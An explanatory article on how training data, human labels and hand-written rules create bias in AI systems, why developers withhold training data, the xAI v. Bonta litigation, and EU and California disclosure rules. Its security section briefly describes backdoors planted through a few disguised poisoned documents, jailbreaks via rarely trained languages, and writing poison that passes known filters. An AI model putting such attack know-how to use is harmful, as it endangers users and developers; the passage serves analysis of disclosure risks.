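# Undisclosed training data and human-made labels as sources of bias in AI systems

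## How data, labels and written rules become a model's decisions

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a job interview, a loan, a medical test or release before trial. Most of these systems get their behaviour from *training data*, the examples they learn from, and often from answers that people have attached to those examples. Engineers also add rules and instructions. Any of these can make a system treat one group worse than another. Developers often publish none of them, so an outsider who sees only the decisions will have trouble telling what caused a difference between groups.

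### Predictive models

A *model* is the part of a system that turns an input into an output. A predictive model takes a list of recorded facts about a case (its *features*) and outputs a guess about something unknown. Developers usually build predictive models by supervised learning. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the example of a spam filter, which learns from emails that people have marked "spam" or "not spam". It picks up patterns that go with each mark and uses them to sort new emails. Each mark is a *label*, the answer attached to a training example. The *target* is the quantity or category the model learns to predict. An *annotator* is whoever assigns the labels, which may be a paid worker, a doctor or sometimes another model.

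Suppose reviewers have given each past job applicant a label y, which is 1 for "qualified" and 0 for "not qualified". A model computes a score r(x) from an applicant's features x, and training adjusts the numbers inside the model to bring the scores as close to the labels as possible, for example by minimising the sum of (r(x) − y)² over all examples. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, shows that when data are plentiful, the best score for a person is the share of positive labels among people with the same features. If reviewers called 70% of applicants with a certain record qualified, the score is 0.7, whether or not the reviewers were right.

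A score becomes a decision when someone sets a threshold and selects everybody above it. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the best threshold is 1/2. More generally, it is c/(c + d), where c is the harm of selecting an unqualified person and d is the harm of rejecting a qualified one. An employer who thinks a bad hire is three times as harmful as a missed good one should therefore select only people who score above 3/4. Somebody has to choose this ratio of harms, because no dataset contains it.

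*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) lists the choices behind such decisions, starting with those made before any data exist: what goal the system serves, which people it covers and which actions it considers. A court that considers only detention, bail and release has already left out text-message reminders and help with transport. The data can also be incomplete. A lender knows who repaid only among the people it lent to, and a credit file that counts only bank loans omits informal lending, which immigrant communities have historically used more.

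The choice of target, the quantity a model is trained to predict, deserves the most suspicion. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists cases in which a model predicts a stand-in, or *proxy label*, for what people care about: the cost of care for medical need, re-arrest for reoffending, and a supervisor's review for job performance. One well-known American health-care algorithm went wrong by predicting patients' costs instead of their needs. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue in their opening chapter, *Introduction*, that a flaw in the target is worse than a flaw in a feature. A flawed target always distorts the predictions because the model learns to reproduce it, whereas a flawed feature may not distort them.

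A model can still be biased against a group after group membership is deleted from its features, because other inputs act as *proxy features*, which reveal membership indirectly. Many weak proxies, such as the websites a person visits, can together identify the group with high accuracy.

### Language models

Developers first train a language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, without any labels from annotators. The model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text, so the correct answer is already in the text. But developers still choose that text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they give more weight to sources they consider good, such as Wikipedia and books, remove duplicates, and apply safety and ethics filters that commonly use rules of thumb.

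Judgements about particular answers enter after pretraining. *ZetaGPT* (2026), a reference implementation of the whole sequence, follows pretraining with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers to instructions. A *reward model* then learns from ratings of answers and scores the language model's output while developers tune it. ZetaGPT's sample answers came from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, rather than from human annotators, so whatever assumptions shaped GPT-4's answers went into the new model's examples. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model, developers chose a fine-tuning mixture of 3.7 million text samples, including some about safety and the model's own identity. Once a chatbot is in service, its developer or operator can also give it a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that comes before the user's message.

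### Two senses of "hand-coded"

"Hand-coded" bias can mean bias in the labels people assign to the examples a model learns from, or bias in a *hand-written rule*. A hand-written rule is a weight, threshold, filter or condition that a person sets and the system does not learn.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of the same textbook, sorts automated decisions partly by this distinction. An employer automates a rule when its software rejects every applicant below a minimum qualification. Software that learns to grade essays as past teachers did automates human judgement, with the teachers' grades as labels. The chapter also describes models that predict an outcome, such as loan repayment, from historical records. Human judgement also enters these models, though less visibly, because people chose the outcome and people or institutions recorded it.

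The distinction between rules and labels matters when looking for a fault. A written rule takes effect whenever a case meets its condition, and anyone with access to the code can read it. The rule may not match the policy behind it, because policies are often vague and programmers fill the gaps with their own judgement. Labels take effect statistically. One wrong label among thousands changes almost nothing, but a consistent pattern of wrong labels changes the scores of people the annotators never saw, and no line of code records it. A system can also combine the two, as in the admissions program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, whose weights were written by hand to match selectors' past decisions.

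The European Commission interprets the EU's AI Act as excluding software based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", but covering systems that draw inferences from knowledge that experts encoded. Under this interpretation, a list of written conditions can fall outside the Act even if it disadvantages a group as much as a learned model would.

### Bias, ordinary error and the four rates

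In statistics, an estimate is biased if it consistently misses the truth in the same direction. If a shop's delivery estimates are always three hours too early, they are biased, but they affect all customers equally. Unlike ordinary error, which occurs regardless of group, bias in the sense that concerns discrimination is a *disparity*, meaning a measured difference between groups in decisions or errors.

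A disparity needs an explanation, but it does not by itself prove unfair treatment. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) modelled a policy of screening everyone whose risk of diabetes exceeds 1.5%. The policy missed 1.7% of White patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes, only because the two groups' risks are distributed differently. Equalising those rates would have meant screening White patients at low risk and skipping some Asian patients at higher risk.

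All the usual measures come from one table, which counts people by what is true of them and what the model decided.

| | Model selects | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | True positives (TP) | False negatives (FN) |
| Not qualified | False positives (FP) | True negatives (TN) |

- Selection rate = (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)
- True positive rate = TP / (TP + FN)
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
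- False discovery rate = FP / (TP + FP)

"Selects" covers any positive decision, welcome or not, so a fraud detector selects a person when it flags them as a suspect. Readers most often confuse the denominators. The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted property whom the model selects, while the false discovery rate is the share of selected people who lack that property. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) connects each measure to somebody's interest. A qualified applicant may care most about the true positive rate, while an employer looks at a measure like the false discovery rate because it covers the people the employer has decided to hire.

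A model can have the same true and false positive rates in two groups but different false discovery rates if the groups differ in their *base rate*, the share of people who have the predicted property. Suppose each group has 100 people, and the model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both. If 50 people in the first group are qualified, the model selects 40 of them and 5 unqualified people, so its false discovery rate is 11%. If only 10 people in the second group are qualified, it selects 8 of them and 9 unqualified people, so its false discovery rate is 53%.

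### A worked example

Groups A and B each contain 100 applicants, of whom 50 are qualified. Past reviewers labeled all 50 as qualified in group A but only 40 in group B, where they passed over ten qualified people with, say, foreign diplomas. They labeled no unqualified person as qualified. A developer trains a model on these records, which include the applicants' diplomas, and the model reproduces the labels perfectly.

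| | A, against the labels | B, against the labels | A, against the truth | B, against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| False negatives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| False positives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True negatives | 50 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
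| False discovery rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model scores 100% in both groups when tested against the labels, but it actually accepts all of A's qualified applicants and only 80% of B's. The reviewers labelled ten qualified applicants in B "not qualified", so the test counts the model's rejections of them as correct. Developers normally test a model on examples they held back from training, but that doesn't reveal the error here because the same reviewers labelled those examples too.

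No calculation on the same records could find the ten mislabeled applicants. If group B had really had only 40 qualified applicants and the reviewers had made no mistakes, every row would contain the same features and labels, and any statistic computed from them would be the same. The gap in selection rates, 50% against 40%, is visible without true labels, but it is consistent with both cases. The reviewers' errors are an example of *label bias*, error in labels that differs systematically between groups. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) defines it formally as a difference between groups in the probability that the label matches the quantity of interest (here 100% in A and 90% in B) and concludes that its presence "cannot be determined on the basis of data alone".

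A more accurate model would also score worse on this test. Suppose a second model correctly identifies all 50 qualified applicants in group B. Ten of them are labelled unqualified, so they count as false positives, giving the model a false positive rate of 17% and a false discovery rate of 20% for that group. A developer who picks the model with the better test score will reject the one that treats the groups equally.

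If the reviewers had instead made ordinary errors, passing over five qualified people in each group, a model that copied them would still miss ten of the 100 qualified applicants, and its overall accuracy would still be 95%. But it would find 90% of the qualified applicants in each group, so there would be no disparity.

### What happens with real labels

Real models rarely copy labels perfectly, so the size of the effect has to be measured. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) changed 20% of one group's positive training labels to negative, the same proportion as in the example, and left the test labels alone. In census data on income, the gap between men's and women's true positive rates grew from 0.08 to 0.21. In a set of chest X-rays, it grew from 0.01 to 0.09. In two other datasets, on reoffending and employment, the gap did not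 change significantly even when the researchers changed all of the group's positive labels.

The difference depends largely on how well the proxy features identify group membership. If a fifth of a group's positive labels are recorded as negative at random, the share of positive labels among its members with any given features falls to 0.8 of what it was. A member then needs a true probability of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 to clear a threshold of 1/2, while everyone else still needs 0.5. But a model can apply this higher bar only if it can infer group membership from the features, and the features in the reoffending and employment data were poor predictors of it. The damage in those datasets spread to the other group, whose true positive rate also fell in the employment data. A small disparity between groups can therefore occur even when the labels are bad and the model is worse for everyone.

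Detecting such damage requires a second measurement that does not have the same error as the labels. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used an American health survey that tested everyone's blood for diabetes and also asked whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with it. A model trained on the diagnoses underestimated the true risk in every group, most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, who may have had fewer chances to be diagnosed.

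Without a second measurement against correct labels, it is hard to guess even whether faulty labels exaggerate or hide a disparity. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, used breast scans on which both radiologists and an automatic tool had outlined the tumours. The same model showed an accuracy gap between younger and older patients of 0.040 against the radiologists' outlines and 0.056 against the automatic ones, so the faulty labels exaggerated the disparity by 40%. Faulty labels can also hide a disparity, as Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) showed in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* by deliberately shrinking the outlines on women's faces in a set of photographs. As the share of shrunken outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between men and women measured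 against them fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points, while the gap measured against the correct outlines rose from 5.5 to 17.0.

Nobody has a full record of who committed offences, so researchers both train and test criminal justice risk models on arrests. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) examined how the assessment of a model's fairness changes under different assumptions about errors in the arrest record. They found that even small biases in that record could call the assessment into question.

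### What a developer may withhold

A developer can withhold the data, the labelling instructions or the rules, and access to one does not replace access to another. If the employer in the example had published only its data, a reader would have found 50 positive labels in group A and 40 in group B, but not the reason for the difference. The *labelling instructions*, the written guidance on which label annotators should give, might have shown that the employer told reviewers to treat foreign diplomas as incomplete. If a filter had instead discarded those ten applications before any reviewer opened them, only the rules would have shown the cause.

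*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) notes that developers of many language models publish the *weights*, the internal numbers that training produced, but often not the exact data mixture, the filtering steps or the list of rejected sources. Outsiders can run such a model and count its decisions, but they cannot look up which texts its developers rejected.

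## Why developers keep training data undisclosed

Companies that build large general-purpose models disclose less about their training data than about most other parts of their work. The companies themselves or outside observers cite six main reasons: advantage over rivals, copyright suits, personal data, data licence terms, missing records and security. Most of these are reasons not to publish the data itself. A developer could accept them and still describe where the data came from, what instructions annotators received and what the filters removed.

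### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers have compiled since 2023, measures how open companies are about their foundation models. A *foundation model* is a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, that companies can build many products on. The researchers write 100 indicators, such as whether a company states the size of its training data, and give a point for each one that the company's disclosures satisfy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies.

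Twenty of the indicators concern data. Twelve cover how the company acquired it, including the largest sources of each kind (public, licensed, taken from users, newly made by people, or generated by other models) and the instructions given to the people who made it. Three cover how the company processed it. The other five cover its size, languages and subject areas, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether someone could rebuild it from the description.

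Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that companies tended to do poorly on both the acquisition and the properties of data, as they had on data in the two earlier editions. The average overall score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and slightly above the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

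The 17-point fall exaggerates how much companies changed. The team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several of them harder to satisfy. It also scored four companies for the first time, and they all did badly: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without those four, the average would have been about 49. Companies that submit a report on themselves score considerably higher, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to do so fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Still, some companies did stop publishing some information. AI21 Labs, one of the top three scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

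The overall score is a poor guide to how open a company is about its data, since a company could score 80 without satisfying any of the twenty data indicators. The index also does not cover firms that specialise in predictive models for hiring, credit or medicine, so it provides no evidence of how secretive they are.

### Advantage over rivals

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report did not describe how the company had built the training dataset, citing competition and safety. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) explains the first reason more fully. It is a court filing against California by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. xAI argues that a model is only as good as its data, so developers spend heavily on finding good sources, particularly ones their competitors do not use. A model trained on such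 a source can answer in ways that a rival's model cannot. If the law makes a developer describe its datasets, rivals can copy its choices, and the developer has less reason to pay for the next search.

The premise about data has some support. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which high-quality proprietary data improved a model's performance. But how much a rival gains depends on what the developer reveals. A rival would gain the most from the dataset itself. It would gain less from a list of sources, because it would still have to collect, license and clean the data, and very little from a statement that the data include public web pages and licensed news. Someone looking for the cause of a disparity may need different information. In the earlier example of an employer whose reviewers passed over people with foreign diplomas, the labelling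 instructions might have explained the disparity but would hardly have helped a competing employer.

Companies that already disclose a great deal can show whether disclosure is ruinous. IBM satisfied six indicators that no other company did, and it formed a top group with Writer and AI21 Labs that averaged 78. A middle group including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta averaged 36. Other developers publish most or all of their training data. As of October 2026, Zingg and colleagues count Ai2's OLMo series, Apple's OpenELM, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 among the models with open weights, open data and an open *pipeline*, meaning the code and documentation for turning the data into the model.

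These developers are in a different position from xAI, though. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, NVIDIA earns its money from chips and Apple from devices, and Ai2 is a nonprofit. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers that release their models' weights, averaged only 30 on the index. Disclosure clearly doesn't have to ruin a company, but these cases don't show how much it would hurt one that depends on its chatbot.

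Wan and colleagues interpret the wide spread of scores as a sign that disclosure depends mostly on how much each company prioritizes it, rather than on industry-wide pressures. But on the 34 indicators about the resources that go into a model, including data, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy. This result, from their own project, fits their interpretation poorly.

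### The trade-secret argument in court

xAI wrote its filing for *xAI v. Bonta*, a suit against California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The company sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the state's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect. The law requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that covers twelve topics. As PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) recounts, xAI posted a limited summary the day after it sued and said that this summary revealed no trade secrets. Full compliance, it argued, would reveal them. California would not promise to leave the company alone, so the judge accepted that it had standing to sue.

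In January xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law while the case continued. To get one, xAI had to show that it was likely to win. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal found that it had not shown this for any of its three constitutional claims.

xAI first argued that forced publication would destroy its trade secrets and so violate the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret. But the owner must identify the secret precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in the field, and xAI had mostly described the industry instead of itself. Its complaint conceded that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use" and never alleged that xAI's own datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.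 JD Supra's *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI's Trade Secret Defense* quotes the judge's description of this as "generalized, abstract pleading". Even a more specific complaint might have failed. In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, the author knew of no case in which anyone had successfully argued that a forced disclosure of trade secrets was a *per se* taking, which is one that courts recognize without weighing the interests involved.

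The second claim was that the law compels speech, which the First Amendment restricts. American courts judge such laws by tests of differing severity. xAI wanted *strict scrutiny*, under which a law must serve a compelling interest and fit it closely. Bernal chose the intermediate test for commercial speech, because the summaries give people information about a product they might use. Under that test, the law must directly advance a substantial state interest and be no more extensive than necessary. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), published in The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the order. The judge thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use information about training data. Yet he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win this claim, since later evidence might show that high-level summaries are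 of limited use or that the law asks for too much.

xAI also raised bias under this claim, complaining that California wanted to expose "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases" and so influence the viewpoints xAI's models express. Bernal answered that the quoted words came from the California Labor Federation, which had argued for the bill, and that nothing in the statute suggests an attempt to control a model's output. He added that some people might use the summaries to avoid models they consider politically biased, and that they are entitled to do so.

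A 2026 survey gives mixed evidence on whether consumers want this information. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers in several countries. Only 28% of the users thought that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders, which suggests an unmet demand. But all three groups wanted transparency mainly for the sake of accuracy and privacy. This lends some support to xAI's view that consumers care more about how a model performs than about technical details of its datasets.

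xAI's third claim was vagueness. The statute does not define "dataset" or "data point", and its list of twelve topics is open-ended, so the company said it could not know when it had disclosed enough. The judge noted that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint, and he thought a precise list was probably clear enough even if it was not exhaustive. The company has a better point about the level of detail. The statute does not specify how detailed a summary must be, and when LawAI published its commentary the attorney general had issued no guidance.

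xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), it argued that California had asserted only "consumer curiosity", which even the lower court considered insufficient, and that the judge had speculated about what the state might prove later. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes the later briefs. California answered that the summaries are factual product information, which helps people compare systems and judge where biases or limitations might come from, and that xAI had still not named a specific secret it would have to publish. In its reply, xAI said that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about which data to collect. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's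 *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which a coalition of scholars and civil society groups joined in support of the state, compares the summary to an ingredient label, since the law asks for neither the datasets nor the source code.

At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry that a broad ruling for the company, now called SpaceXAI, could also undo disclosure laws unrelated to training data.

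xAI's trade-secret argument has so far failed only in the general form the company pleaded. If the case goes to trial, xAI can still try to show that a particular fact about its datasets is secret and valuable, and that the law requires the company to disclose it.

### Copyright suits and personal data

Smith and colleagues list exposure to copyright claims among the reasons companies may withhold details, and Zingg and colleagues explain the incentive. Developers often train language models on text scraped from the internet, which can include copyrighted work. If a developer publishes the dataset, any author can search it for their own writing; otherwise, the author has to find another way to prove that the model learned from it. Anthropic settled one case about training data, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. Zingg and colleagues report that legal uncertainty has already led to a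 decline in open training data.

Legal risk explains secrecy well but does little to justify it, because the developer benefits by making it harder for other people to learn whether they have a claim. However, the risk falls unfairly on developers that publish their data, while their closed competitors largely avoid it. Developers that publish may respond by training on narrower or poorer data. Publishing even a summary carries some of this risk. California's law requires developers to state whether their datasets include copyrighted material, and disclosing that they do gives a potential plaintiff a starting point.

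Privacy is a stronger reason for withholding the data itself. Web scrapes contain personal information, and anyone could search a published copy for it. The loan files and medical scans used to train many predictive models are even more sensitive. Zingg and colleagues point out that publishing the work of human annotators also raises ethical questions.

Keeping training data secret protects privacy less than it might seem to. Researchers have extracted training data from closed models by querying them, and models can infer sensitive facts about people from data that most would consider harmless. Secrecy can also hide privacy breaches. A group of AI researchers and organisations told the Ninth Circuit that undisclosed training data "can conceal personal information", as well as copyrighted or illegal material, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI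 transparency Law* (2026). Privacy is also little reason to withhold a description of the data, since a developer can state that a dataset contains medical records, and from which years, without identifying a patient.

### Licences and missing records

Sometimes a developer has no right to publish its training data. Developers license data from news publishers and online platforms, and an owner who sells access is unlikely to let the buyer give the data away. NVIDIA releases much of the data behind Nemotron 3 but holds some back because it lacks the right to redistribute it.

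A ban on redistribution does not stop the developer from naming the seller or stating how much of the data was licensed, though a confidentiality clause might. Outsiders cannot tell how common such clauses are because, as Wan and colleagues note, little is known about these contracts, including what they cost. NVIDIA's practice suggests that licensing is a reason to withhold only the licensed part of a dataset, and that the developer is free to publish the rest.

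Another objection is that disclosure laws can require records that nobody has. California's law applies to models released since January 2022, more than two and a half years before the governor signed it, so a developer that did not note when it first used each dataset would have to reconstruct the dates. More detailed requirements would be harder to meet. PPC Land describes the TRAIN Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2025, as an effort to make developers disclose their use of copyrighted material. If such a law required a list of every work, a developer that had scraped the web without keeping an inventory could not comply.

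Outsiders will have trouble telling a missing record from a withheld one. In a copyright case against it, Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. In September 2026, the judge told Meta's lawyer that the likelihood of its having used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", as Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports. The small number could mean that Meta lost track of the others or that it did not look hard enough.

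The objection is a weak argument against publishing a summary. California accepts ranges for the size of a dataset and estimates for datasets that keep changing, and it does not expressly require a searchable list of works. For the transparency index, developers are asked to name the five largest sources of each kind, which they ought to know. Developers of fully open models have shown that detailed records are possible, at least for those who plan to publish from the start. Some of them, however, release a list of web addresses instead of the texts, so their records can decay as the pages later change or disappear.

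A developer that really does lack records of what its data contain has a problem beyond disclosure, because it can hardly have checked which groups are missing or who assigned the labels.

### The security case against full openness

OpenAI's second reason in 2023 was safety. Zingg and colleagues have since argued in detail, on security grounds, against assuming that more openness is always better. They start with a comparison to open-source software, where anyone can read the source code, rebuild the program from it and check that the result matches the distributed version bit by bit. If enough people look, they will probably find hidden functions.

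For language models, this chain breaks at two points. First, training is not deterministic, so running the same pipeline on the same data twice gives different weights. Retraining a large model is also extremely expensive, so an outsider has no practical way to confirm by retraining that the published data produced the published model. Other verification methods have worked on models with about a billion weights but are not yet efficient enough for the largest ones. Second, the data are too large to inspect closely. An attacker can plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off, with only a few poisoned documents, and can disguise those documents. Users of a fully open model therefore still have to trust its developer to a significant degree.

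Disclosure can also help attackers. Safety training often works less well in languages that were rare in the training data, so a harmful request that a model refuses in English may succeed in one of those languages. Published data would show an attacker which languages to try. Someone who knows how a developer filters its data can write poisoned text that passes the filter. Developers also have no quick, reliable way to repair defects once they are found. Lighter methods such as further fine-tuning sometimes only hide the problem, and retraining from scratch costs too much to do after every discovery.

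Much of this case concerns a model's weights more than its data. Anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the model's safety training, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Describing a dataset creates neither danger. The argument about languages also applies to a summary of the data, since a breakdown by language is one of the transparency index's criteria. But speakers of a rare language have an interest in knowing that a model's safeguards work badly in it, and the developer can strengthen those safeguards by adding safety examples in that language.

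The difficulty of finding backdoors also matters less to someone investigating bias, because label bias leaves more to find. A backdoor may depend on a handful of documents that an attacker has carefully hidden, while label bias works only through many examples. The investigator has to trust that the developer published the data it really used. Anyone with access to the model can partly check this by using patterns in the data to predict how the model should treat particular cases, then testing those predictions.

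Disclosing filters creates a more serious conflict, because the rule that decides which texts to discard may explain why a group's writing is missing from the data, but it is also what someone trying to poison the data most wants to know. A developer could show the rule to a regulator or an independent auditor without publishing it. Zingg and colleagues advise judging the openness of weights, data and pipeline separately, and do not recommend any single level. They accept that access to the pipeline helps auditors establish who is accountable for a faulty dataset.

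## Reading the disclosures that developers publish

Two laws now require developers to publish a *training-data summary*, a description of the data behind a model. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) covers generative AI, which produces content such as text, images, video or audio. A summary can give someone looking for bias grounds for suspicion, for example if most of the text is in English or another model wrote some of the examples. The summary will rarely show whether this affected the model's decisions. Neither law requires a summary for a model that only predicts, such as one that scores loan applicants, so many hiring, credit and medical systems will have none.

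### The EU template

The AI Act requires developers, which it calls providers, to fill in a form about the content used to train their models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) divides the form into three parts: general information, data sources and data processing. The form covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. Providers must publish it by the time a model reaches the EU market, but they have until August 2027 for models already on the market before 2 August 2025.

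The first part covers the model's name, the kinds of content in the data, the date of the newest data, the languages and the total size. The provider gives the size by ticking one of three bands. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one model in it may have had 10,000 times as much text as another. Maynard, a blogger who collects these summaries, found GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only three billion parameters in the top band. The template does not require the exact mix of sources either, so a reader cannot work out what share of the text comes from any one community.

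This part also contains the field that matters most for bias, which asks for other characteristics of the data, such as "national/regional or demographic specificities", but only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to describe. A developer that never checked which groups its data represent can therefore leave the field blank. Some developers volunteer more. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the summary for Bielik, a Polish model, mentions Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland. A reader who knows this can test the model in those languages.

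The second part sorts the data by source:

- **Public datasets.** The provider names and links every large one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type.
- **Private datasets.** For data licensed from rightsholders, the provider states only that it has some and whether they are text, images or something else. It names other private datasets if they are publicly known and describes the rest in general terms.
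- **Scraped websites.** The provider names its crawlers (the programs that collect pages) and describes the content, including its "geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics". It also lists the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, or fewer if it is a small company.
- **User data.** The provider states whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other products.
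- **Synthetic data.** The provider names the models that generated training examples.
- **Other sources.** These include datasets that people labelled for the provider, and human-generated data from reinforcement learning, such as ratings of answers. The template asks for a narrative description.

The entry on synthetic data can reveal assumptions inherited from another model, as when ZetaGPT learned from answers written by GPT-4. But the entry need not mention models that only "clean or enrich" data, such as one that writes image descriptions used as labels to train an image generator. If that model calls women in white coats nurses and men in white coats doctors, the generator may learn the same association.

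In the third part, the provider describes how it respected authors' opt-outs from data mining and how it removed illegal content. The template expressly excludes other choices about which data to keep, so the provider need not disclose a quality filter that discards a dialect. The Commission designed the template to keep exactly how providers curate their data confidential.

### California's twelve topics

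The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), which xAI is challenging in court, requires developers to post a summary on their websites. It must cover:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a range
4. the types of data points, which for labelled data means the types of labels
5. whether the data include material under copyright, trademark or patent
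6. whether the developer bought or licensed the data
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose
10. when the data were collected
11. when the developer first used them
12. whether the developer used synthetic data.

The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft, and national security systems that only a federal body can use. Its definition of the public also excludes a hospital's medical staff, so a generative tool built only for them appears to need no summary, even if patients' care depends heavily on it.

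Neither text asks who the annotators were or what instructions they followed.

| Subject | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | A description of datasets that people labelled for the provider | The types of labels |
| Annotators | Not asked | Not asked |
| Labelling instructions | Not asked | Not asked |
| Groups represented | Demographic details where available and practicable, and for scraped content | Not asked |
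| Filters | Opt-outs and illegal content only | Whether the developer cleaned the data, and why |

If California's law applied to the employer in the foreign-diploma example, the employer could report that it had used 200 past applications from its own files, labelled "qualified" or "not qualified", and that they contained personal information. It could address all twelve topics truthfully without revealing that the reviewers had treated foreign diplomas differently. Unlike either law, the Transparency Index covers the instructions given to people who create training data.

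### How the AI Accountability Lab grades summaries

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades the EU summaries on two scales. *Transparency* measures how fully and clearly a summary provides the information. *Usefulness* measures whether people can find it, understand it and act on it.

Blankvoort and colleagues turned the template into 242 separate checks, such as whether the provider gives its contact details. An evaluator scores each check 1 for sufficient, 0.5 for partly sufficient or 0 for insufficient, and multiplies the score by a weight for the item's importance. Each check assesses one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards transparency, while accessibility and comprehension count towards usefulness. The evaluator averages the transparency and usefulness scores separately, first within each section of the summary and then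 across the sections, and converts each result into a letter grade from A+ to F. In the study, a second researcher checked the first researcher's scores.

These grades measure how well a provider filled in the form. The researchers chose the weights themselves and had not yet tested the method with the summaries' intended users. Their method also leaves out questions that do not apply to a model, so a short answer can get a high grade. Bria AI reported training its Bria 3.2 model only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. The model has a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, but a reader cannot tell from those grades which groups appear in the licensed material.

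### The grades in December 2026

In early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries, and the lab had graded 64 of them. The page also listed 46 models that, on a preliminary analysis, needed a summary but seemed to have none.

| Developer | Models | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
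| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemma 4 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra and five others | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 and six other entries | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

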